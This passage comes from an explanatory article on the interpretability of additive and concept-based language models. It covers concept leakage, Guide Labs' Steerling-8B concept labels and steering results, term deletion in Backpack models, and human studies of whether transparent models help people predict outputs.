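*Measuring What Matters* (2026) evaluated four designs using measures similar to the two mutual-information measures. Each score is the average excess information, so zero means no leakage.

| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
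| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Concept embeddings give each concept a vector instead of one number, which leaves more room for extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argued that richer representations tend to increase leakage, and these scores are consistent with that, although they come from a single training run of each design. A low score can mislead, however, because the energy-based model has almost no leakage only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its labels may be accurate, but they don't explain the prediction.

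### Living with leakage

Rounding every activation to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the bird example but reduce accuracy to 50%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that practical models usually face this trade-off, because nobody can list every concept a task needs. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the information gets through in some other way. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds well when people correct its concepts.

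Steerling-8B adds variables without names, which is one way to let the information through. The 2025 survey presents this as a remedy, on the theory that named concepts leak because the bottleneck is too small, but Espinosa Zarlenga counts the added variables as a direct route for leakage. Both views seem reasonable, since the extra variables may reduce leakage into the named concepts, but the named concepts then explain less of the prediction.

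He proposes two conditions for benign leakage. The unnamed variables should contain all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the named concepts, and the information about each named concept should stay in that concept's own variable. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can still increase the model's error by any amount, even when the first condition holds almost exactly and the second holds exactly.

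Correcting one component of an additive decomposition can make the model's output less accurate. Suppose a concept adds 5 to a logit when its activation is 1, and the logit's ideal value is 5. The concept is fully present, but the model gives it an activation of only 0.4, so it contributes 2. An unnamed variable contributes the other 3, which makes the total correct. If someone raises the concept's activation to 1 and leaves the unnamed variable alone, the total becomes 8. The unnamed variable had been compensating for the low activation, and a label on it would not have revealed this.

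Correcting only some of the concepts can be worse than correcting all of them. If two concepts have effects of 5 and −5, and both have an activation of 0.4 when it should be 1, their contributions of 2 and −2 cancel. Correcting both leaves the total at 0, but correcting only the first raises it to 3. Verghese and colleagues point out that people will usually correct only a few of a model's concepts, since there may be hundreds. Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, which minimises the error after a user has corrected every concept, reduced the harm from full corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any step in a series of corrections that increases the error. Together, the two methods made harmful partial corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

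Guide Labs recognises that Steerling-8B could leak in the same way, because the language-modelling loss can push its activations to carry whatever helps to predict the next word. The main protection is to replace the model's own activations with correct labels, which can't carry extra information. Guide Labs phased this out during mid-training, so the protection was weakest at the end. None of the four interpretability measures it reports directly tests for leakage, which could occur even in a model that detects "black wings" perfectly.

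### The human study of concept names

Guide Labs did test whether people recognise its concepts. The worry was that a language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in text with that label, ranked by

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "mortgage" makes up 0.2% of the words in text labelled with a concept and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

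The study sampled 100 concepts from across the library. Nine people saw only the word lists, wrote a name for each list they were given and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. They judged the words recognisable in 55% of their 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent or noisy in 17%. Agreement was moderate, and the raters were unanimous on whether the list was coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

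For 34 of the 100 concepts, eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists, without knowing where each name came from.

| Candidate name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs label, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Label written by another participant | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in the library's taxonomy | 2.08 |
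| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 |

The raters gave the wrong names low scores, which shows that they were not approving every plausible name. The machine-written labels also had a larger advantage when the word list was clearer, which suggests that the language model based its names on the evidence. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, though, because the language model had seen 50 to 100 tags for each cluster, while the participants had seen only the word list.

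The study tests the concept library, not the variables inside Steerling-8B. The word lists came from labelled training text, so the result would be the same if Guide Labs had never trained the model. "Retail banking" could accurately describe a group of texts even if the model's variable of that name responded to something else. Guide Labs describes the study as validating the labelling procedure rather than each concept.

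### Whether the model's variables match the names

Guide Labs uses a separate alignment score to check how well the names match what the concepts do in the model. It takes a random sample of named concepts and finds the words that each concept's vector promotes most. A language model then compares these words with the concept's label and description, and rates the match from 1 to 5. Steerling-8B averages 3.77, where 3 means that some words are relevant but many are off topic, and 4 means that most words fit, with minor noise.

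This is evidence that the vectors are related to their names, particularly as no training loss directly rewards the match. But an average of 3.77 is compatible with many poor labels, and like any top-word list, the score leaves out the words that a concept suppresses and any extra information in its activation. The judge, Mistral-Small, also wrote the labels, so it may miss the same things in both roles. Guide Labs argues that the human study justifies using a language model as the judge, because people could also match words to names. That is reasonable support for the method, but the participants never rated the vectors.

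The labels for the unnamed concepts have weaker support, because the language model that rated the concepts' crispness for Guide Labs saw only their top words and the labels based on those words. A high score shows that the words share a theme, but not that the theme describes the concept's other effects or the texts in which the concept is active.

### Control without a clean label

One reply is that a component can be useful even if nobody can name it properly. To choose which senses to edit in their gender-bias test, Skianis and colleagues compared only each sense's effects on "he" and "she". This uses two of the sense's roughly 50,000 scores and requires no view about what the sense means. Hewitt and colleagues had found their gender sense by reading word lists, but they too consider it incidental that the bias was in sense 10.

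This works because the engineer already knows which outputs to change and can measure the side effects. The reply is much weaker for someone who reads a list of concepts to find out why a model gave some advice. If "Risk and Danger" is at the top of the list, the reader can rely only on that name, so a misleading name makes the explanation wrong even though the number beside it is correct.

Labels may also become more accurate as models grow. In Guide Labs' smaller models, the alignment score rose with the computing power used for training, and a curve fitted to those models predicted 3.87 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 3.77. Training the same model for longer did not steadily raise its score, which peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and then slipped. The fitted curve levels off at 3.92, but the uncertainty ranges from about 3.8 to the maximum of 5, so labels in much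 larger models could be nearly perfect or almost no better than they are now.

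## Whether the contributions let people predict the model

A label such as "Retail banking" is useful mainly because it helps people predict what the model will do. Prediction is a demanding test of understanding because a person has to commit to an answer before anyone runs the model. With additive models, the person usually has to predict how the logit will change if one term, component or word is different. An exact sum is enough to predict some of these changes completely but hardly helps with others.

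### Deleting a term, editing a component, changing the text

In the "savings bank" example, the simplest change is to delete one term and leave every weight unchanged. Without sense 1 of "bank", the logit for "loan" falls from 3.2 to −0.8. Anyone can work this out by subtraction, and the answer must be right because the model computes the logit by adding the four terms.

Exactness alone is not enough to predict the effect of editing a component everywhere. The component must also be the same in every text, and the weights must not depend on it. Backpacks meet both conditions, so halving a sense vector halves its contribution in every text. But this holds only for the next word. If the edit leads the model to write "account" instead of "loan", the network computes new weights for the following word from the changed text.

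The exact sum applies only to the original text. Deleting "savings" lowers the logit by 1.2, from 3.2 to 2, although the word's two terms in the table add up to only 0.1. This happens because the weights for each sense number must add up to 1. "Bank" is now the only word left, so both of its senses get a weight of 1, and the logit is 5 − 3 = 2. Similarly, an input to a B-cos unit can contribute nothing and still change the output. Here the rule for the weights is enough to work out the new logit because only one word is left. With two or more, someone would have to run the network again.

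Sums computed after training can have the same problem. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a model on data about the Titanic's passengers. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. They explained this prediction with a method that considers one fact at a time and records how the prediction changes. When the method considered the boy's class before his age, second class lowered his chances by 7 percentage points. When it considered his age first, second class raised them by 48 points. Both sums reach the same total, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them about how the boy would have fared in third class.

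In its technical report on Steerling-8B, Guide Labs separates changes to the input from changes to a model's internal variables. To predict the effect of removing a word, it follows the logit while gradually turning the word's vector into the vector for the mask marker, which the model learned to treat as missing information. It does not use the concept sum for this prediction.

### Removing terms from a Backpack

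Skianis and colleagues tested the effect of deleting terms in their differential Backpack and in the variants they had trained alongside it. At 300 positions in held-out text, they removed the ten terms that contributed most to the target word's logit, one at a time, and compared each change in the logit with the term's contribution. In every model with a linear output, the two agreed to about one part in a million. This follows from the algebra, so the result mainly confirms that the code adds up the right numbers. In the two models with a nonlinear layer after the sum, the rank correlation between contributions and actual changes was only 0.77 and 0.82, and a typical contribution was wrong by nearly half.

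They also removed all ten terms together, which lowered the log-probability of the target word by an average of 3.7 nats, equivalent to dividing its probability by about 42. Removing ten random terms lowered it by 0.01 nats. In a third test, they kept only the top ten terms.

| How the model combines senses | Rank correlation | Nats lost without the top ten | Nats lost with only the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
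| Picks a single token for each sense | 1.00 | 5.97 | −0.27 |
| Softmax weights (original Backpack) | 1.00 | 3.49 | 1.43 |
| Difference of two softmax maps | 1.00 | 3.74 | 1.22 |
| Unconstrained weights | 1.00 | 1.14 | 4.88 |
| Softmax weights, then a nonlinear layer | 0.77 | 3.39 | 1.45 |
| Difference of two maps, then a nonlinear layer | 0.82 | 3.10 | 1.26 |

The last two columns are more informative because the algebra does not determine them. The model with unconstrained weights is as exact as the others, but its top ten terms account for much less of the prediction, so a reader would learn less from a short list. The models with a nonlinear layer have sums that are far from exact, yet their top ten terms matter about as much as those of their exact counterparts. Exactness made it possible to calculate the size of each effect but made little difference to finding the terms that matter.

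### Edits that reach every text

The gender edits in the same study show that editing a component can have regular effects. Skianis and colleagues measured the gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she" after profession nouns. Because this gap equals the difference between two logits, halving a sense's weights should move it exactly half as far in any one sentence as removing the sense. In the differential Backpack with 170 million parameters, halving the most gendered sense of each noun reduced the average gap from 1.92 to 1.62, and removing it reduced the gap to 1.38. Halving had slightly more than half the effect of removal, probably because the average ignores the direction of each gap, so when removal pushes a gap past zero, the overshoot counts as remaining gap.

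The side effects grew faster. A standard measure of how far the probabilities of other words shifted rose from 0.004 when the sense was halved to 0.015 when it was removed, so doubling the edit roughly quadrupled the shift. An engineer could have calculated this beforehand from the sense's contributions to all 50,257 logits, but not from its contributions to "he" and "she" alone.

A much larger edit, described earlier, deletes every negative weight in the trained model. It raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350 in the smallest model, from 23.2 to 252 in the middle one and from 20.0 to 376 in the largest. The edit affects only the last step, so the sum is still exact, as it is when one term is removed. Someone with the complete list of terms could have calculated every new logit without running the network again. But someone who had read only a few short lists of top terms would have had little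 reason to expect such a large increase in perplexity.

Some of the damage may come from how Skianis and colleagues made the edit. After deleting the negative weights, they rescaled the rest to keep the original total. In the smallest model, the weights of a sense add up to about 0.15 on average, and 45% of the total absolute weight is negative. These averages imply that the positive weights of a typical sense add up to roughly 0.8 and the negative ones to roughly −0.7. Rescaling would then shrink the positive weights to about a fifth of their size, which flattens the logits even where the negative terms had little effect.

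### Steering a model whose sum was exact

Guide Labs has made stronger claims about control. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that because each logit is an explicit function of concept activations and vectors, people can intervene on them "with predictable effects". This is true when someone sets an activation inside the concept module and holds the other terms fixed. Nguyen describes suppressing a concept this way, by removing its activation.

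To steer towards a concept, the model scales the concept's vector to length 1, multiplies it by a strength, and adds it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The remaining layers then process the altered state, and the concept heads compute all their activations from the result. Steering therefore resembles a change to the text more than a change to a term in the sum, because it can alter every weight.

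Guide Labs adjusts the strength of each concept's vector so that its largest direct effect on any word's logit is the same for every concept. If a vector adds at most 0.5 to any logit at strength 1 and the target is 10, the strength is set to 20. This calculation uses the fixed direct effects and leaves out how the layers in between will respond.

Guide Labs tested steering with 72 randomly chosen concepts on a late checkpoint from the main training run. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 on both how strongly it expressed the concept and its quality. The last column of the table is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low. "Short run" refers to a trial of mid-training on 10 billion tokens, with and without the steering training described below.

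| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoint, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Late checkpoint, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Late checkpoint, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short run without steering training, steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short run with steering training, steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
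| Full mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

On the late checkpoint, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. Steering also did not generalize to less frequent concepts, roughly a third of which stayed near zero activation throughout the text at every steering strength.

The decomposition of this checkpoint was exact despite the failure. The failure was possible because a concept's vector determines its effect on the output, while a separate head computes its activation from the hidden state. Exactness does not require that head to respond to the concept's own vector. Suppose a concept has the vector (1, 0) and its head responds only to the second entry of the hidden state. Adding (5, 0) to the hidden state then does not change the activation. The module still passes on the whole hidden state, so the added vector can reach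 the logits, but the decomposition attributes its effect to the residual or to the unnamed concepts. The named concept's contribution stays near zero, and a reader could not have predicted this from the original decomposition.

Guide Labs attributes both the poor text and the unresponsive concepts to training. The model had never been trained with injected concepts, so it had not learned to respond to them. For mid-training, Guide Labs prepared about 400 million tokens of text with labels for individual tokens, because the earlier labels covered whole chunks and could not show where an injected concept should take effect. It injected each concept at the masked positions where the concept applied and added two losses. The first is the negative logarithm of the concept's activation at those positions, which is 4.6 for an activation of 0.01 and 0.1 for an activation of 0.9. Because an active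 concept can still promote filler words, the second loss falls when the model gives more probability to words that are unusually common in text about the concept.

This training took four phases of 90 steps each, near the start of mid-training. Afterwards, a single injection at a strength of 1 activated the target concept. The average scores also improved, but the short runs suggest that the steering training caused only part of the gain. The concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208 without steering training and to 1.244 with it. Steering training more clearly improved quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139. Even after full mid-training, steering had a slightly lower harmonic mean than prompting had on the earlier checkpoint.

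Suppressing the publishing concept made unrelated words such as "problem" more likely, because the concept's vector had been lowering their logits. People could have predicted this from the vector's negative effects, which are part of the sum, but not from the concept's label alone.

### How many terms a person has to read

A person can use only as much of the sum as they can read. At one term per second, reading the 8,192 terms behind a single logit in a full Backpack context would take over two hours. Steerling-8B's limit of 160 concepts cuts this to under three minutes per logit.

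The obvious remedy is to read only the largest terms. In the differential Backpack, keeping only the ten largest terms left the target word's probability at about 30% of its original value. That is good for ten terms out of thousands, but it still leaves out a lot.

A short list of contributions is less helpful when large terms cancel. For example, a logit of 3.2 might be the sum of one term of 5.0, one of −4.5 and ninety of 0.03 each. The two largest terms add up to 0.5, and the ninety small ones, which a short list would leave out, supply the other 2.7. Signed weights make cancellation easier, but it can happen even in the original Backpack with two senses. Skianis and colleagues give a construction in which sense 1 of every word is 1.5 times some vector and sense 2 is −0.5 times the same vector. A word on its own then produces exactly that vector, but the reader sees two opposing contributions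 when one would be enough. In their artificial task, training did not produce this solution with two senses, but with four or more, the senses increasingly learned to cancel.

A term can also be large without affecting which word the model ranks higher. In the version of the "savings bank" example that included "account", sense 1 of "bank" contributed 4.0 to the logits of both words. It was the largest term for each word, but it did not change the difference between their logits.

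### What computers can work out about additive models

People could have a computer read the contributions and answer specific questions. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how hard it is to compute the answers for generalized additive models, where each term depends on only one input. The classifiers in the paper output "yes" when the sum of the terms is at least zero.

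People may want to know which inputs are enough to guarantee the model's answer. Suppose three inputs contribute 5, 2 and −1, so the sum is 6, and the lowest they could contribute is −1, −2 and −4 respectively. If only the first input stays fixed, the sum could fall to 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, which reverses the answer. If the first two stay fixed, the sum cannot fall below 5 + 2 − 4 = 3, so those two are enough. A computer can find the smallest such set by ranking the inputs by how far each could lower the sum, if it can find the lowest value of each contribution.

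In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method can achieve this in general if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe.

| Question about one classifier | Inputs with few possible values | Continuous inputs, a neural network for each term |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer? | Easy | Hard |
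| How few inputs must change to reverse the answer? | Easy | Hard |
| Can this input ever affect the answer? | Hard | Hard |
| With some inputs fixed, how often does the answer stay the same? | Hard | Hard |

The third question is hard even though the model's form is simple. An input that adds only 0.001 matters if some combination of the other inputs brings the sum within 0.001 of zero, and checking whether one exists can require searching a vast number of combinations. When neural networks compute the contributions, the first two questions are hard as well, because finding a network's lowest value can be hard even when it has a single input. Both questions are easy when smooth curves called splines replace the networks.

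When inputs have few possible values, the first two questions are hard to answer for an ordinary neural network but easy for an additive one. The third is equally hard for both. Bassan and colleagues also suggest ways to avoid some of the hard cases, such as grouping continuous inputs into a few ranges or rounding the model's coefficients.

Although Backpacks and Steerling-8B are not generalized additive models, questions about deleting their terms have a similar form, because each term is either present or absent. In the "savings bank" example, the logit for "account" was 3.5 and the logit for "loan" was 3.2. To find the fewest deletions that would put "loan" ahead, one subtracts each term's contribution to "loan" from its contribution to "account" and deletes the terms with the largest differences first. Sense 2 of "bank" has the largest difference, 0.6. Deleting it changes the logits to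 3.8 for "account" and 4.1 for "loan", so one deletion is enough. Changing words in the text also changes the weights, so finding which words to change depends on a whole Transformer.

### Whether people predict transparent models better

The most thorough experiments with people used models far simpler than any of these. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. The rounded predictions for the test apartments were the same in every group, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

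In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten apartments for practice and twelve for the test. For each test apartment, participants who had a model first guessed its prediction, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no coefficients. Both models were exact sums with fixed weights, the most favourable case for an additive decomposition, yet eight terms were enough to remove the benefit of seeing the coefficients.

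Knowing how the model worked did not make people better at using it. They followed the clear two-feature model about as closely as the opaque eight-feature one. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to accept the predictions unchanged.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predictions were far too high. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see that coefficient corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The predictions were wrong because the model didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and a list of contributions has no row for a factor the model leaves out.

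Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with clear models corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note identifying the unusual apartments, and among them the disadvantage of the clear models almost disappeared. This supports the explanation, but it also means that the note helped participants and the coefficients did not.

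Later studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted demand for rental bikes. Those who saw a transparent model made smaller errors on average than those who saw an opaque one, but the comparison was only descriptive. Letting people adjust the model's predictions had a clearer effect. The average error was 128 when they could not change its predictions and 100 when they could use the model freely.

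*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) also used bike rentals. The researchers deliberately trained a generalized additive model on too little data, so that it learned implausible patterns such as higher demand in strong winds. In a preliminary study, 42 people saw plots of every shape function and practised on sixteen cases, receiving the true answer after each one. The model got half of these cases badly wrong. On new cases without feedback, the participants' average error was 99, compared with 121 for the model.

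People had therefore learned to correct the model, but the plots may not have been the reason. Every participant saw them, so there was no comparison group, and the feedback and ordinary knowledge of cycling could account for the improvement. The questions about the model itself are a better test. Participants correctly answered 48% of the questions about its behaviour, where guessing would give 20%, and 33% of Kruschel and colleagues' questions about where it made large errors, where guessing would give 17%. If people guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about a third of the answers to the first set and a fifth to the second, even though the plots described the model completely and the average session lasted 74 minutes.

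These participants also knew that the model was imperfect and had seen it fail. Without such a warning, explanations can make people trust a model too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations of individual recommendations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even wrong ones.

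It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. The participants were mostly laypeople in short online sessions, whereas an engineer can sort the terms, delete some and run the model again. On the other hand, the apartment model had at most eight weights, all fixed. The human evaluations of B-cos explanations and of Guide Labs' concept names asked people for ratings and names, not predictions. A more direct test would be to show people the four contributions for "savings bank" and ask for the logit without "savings", since someone who reads the table correctly could answer 3.1 and be wrong by 1.1.
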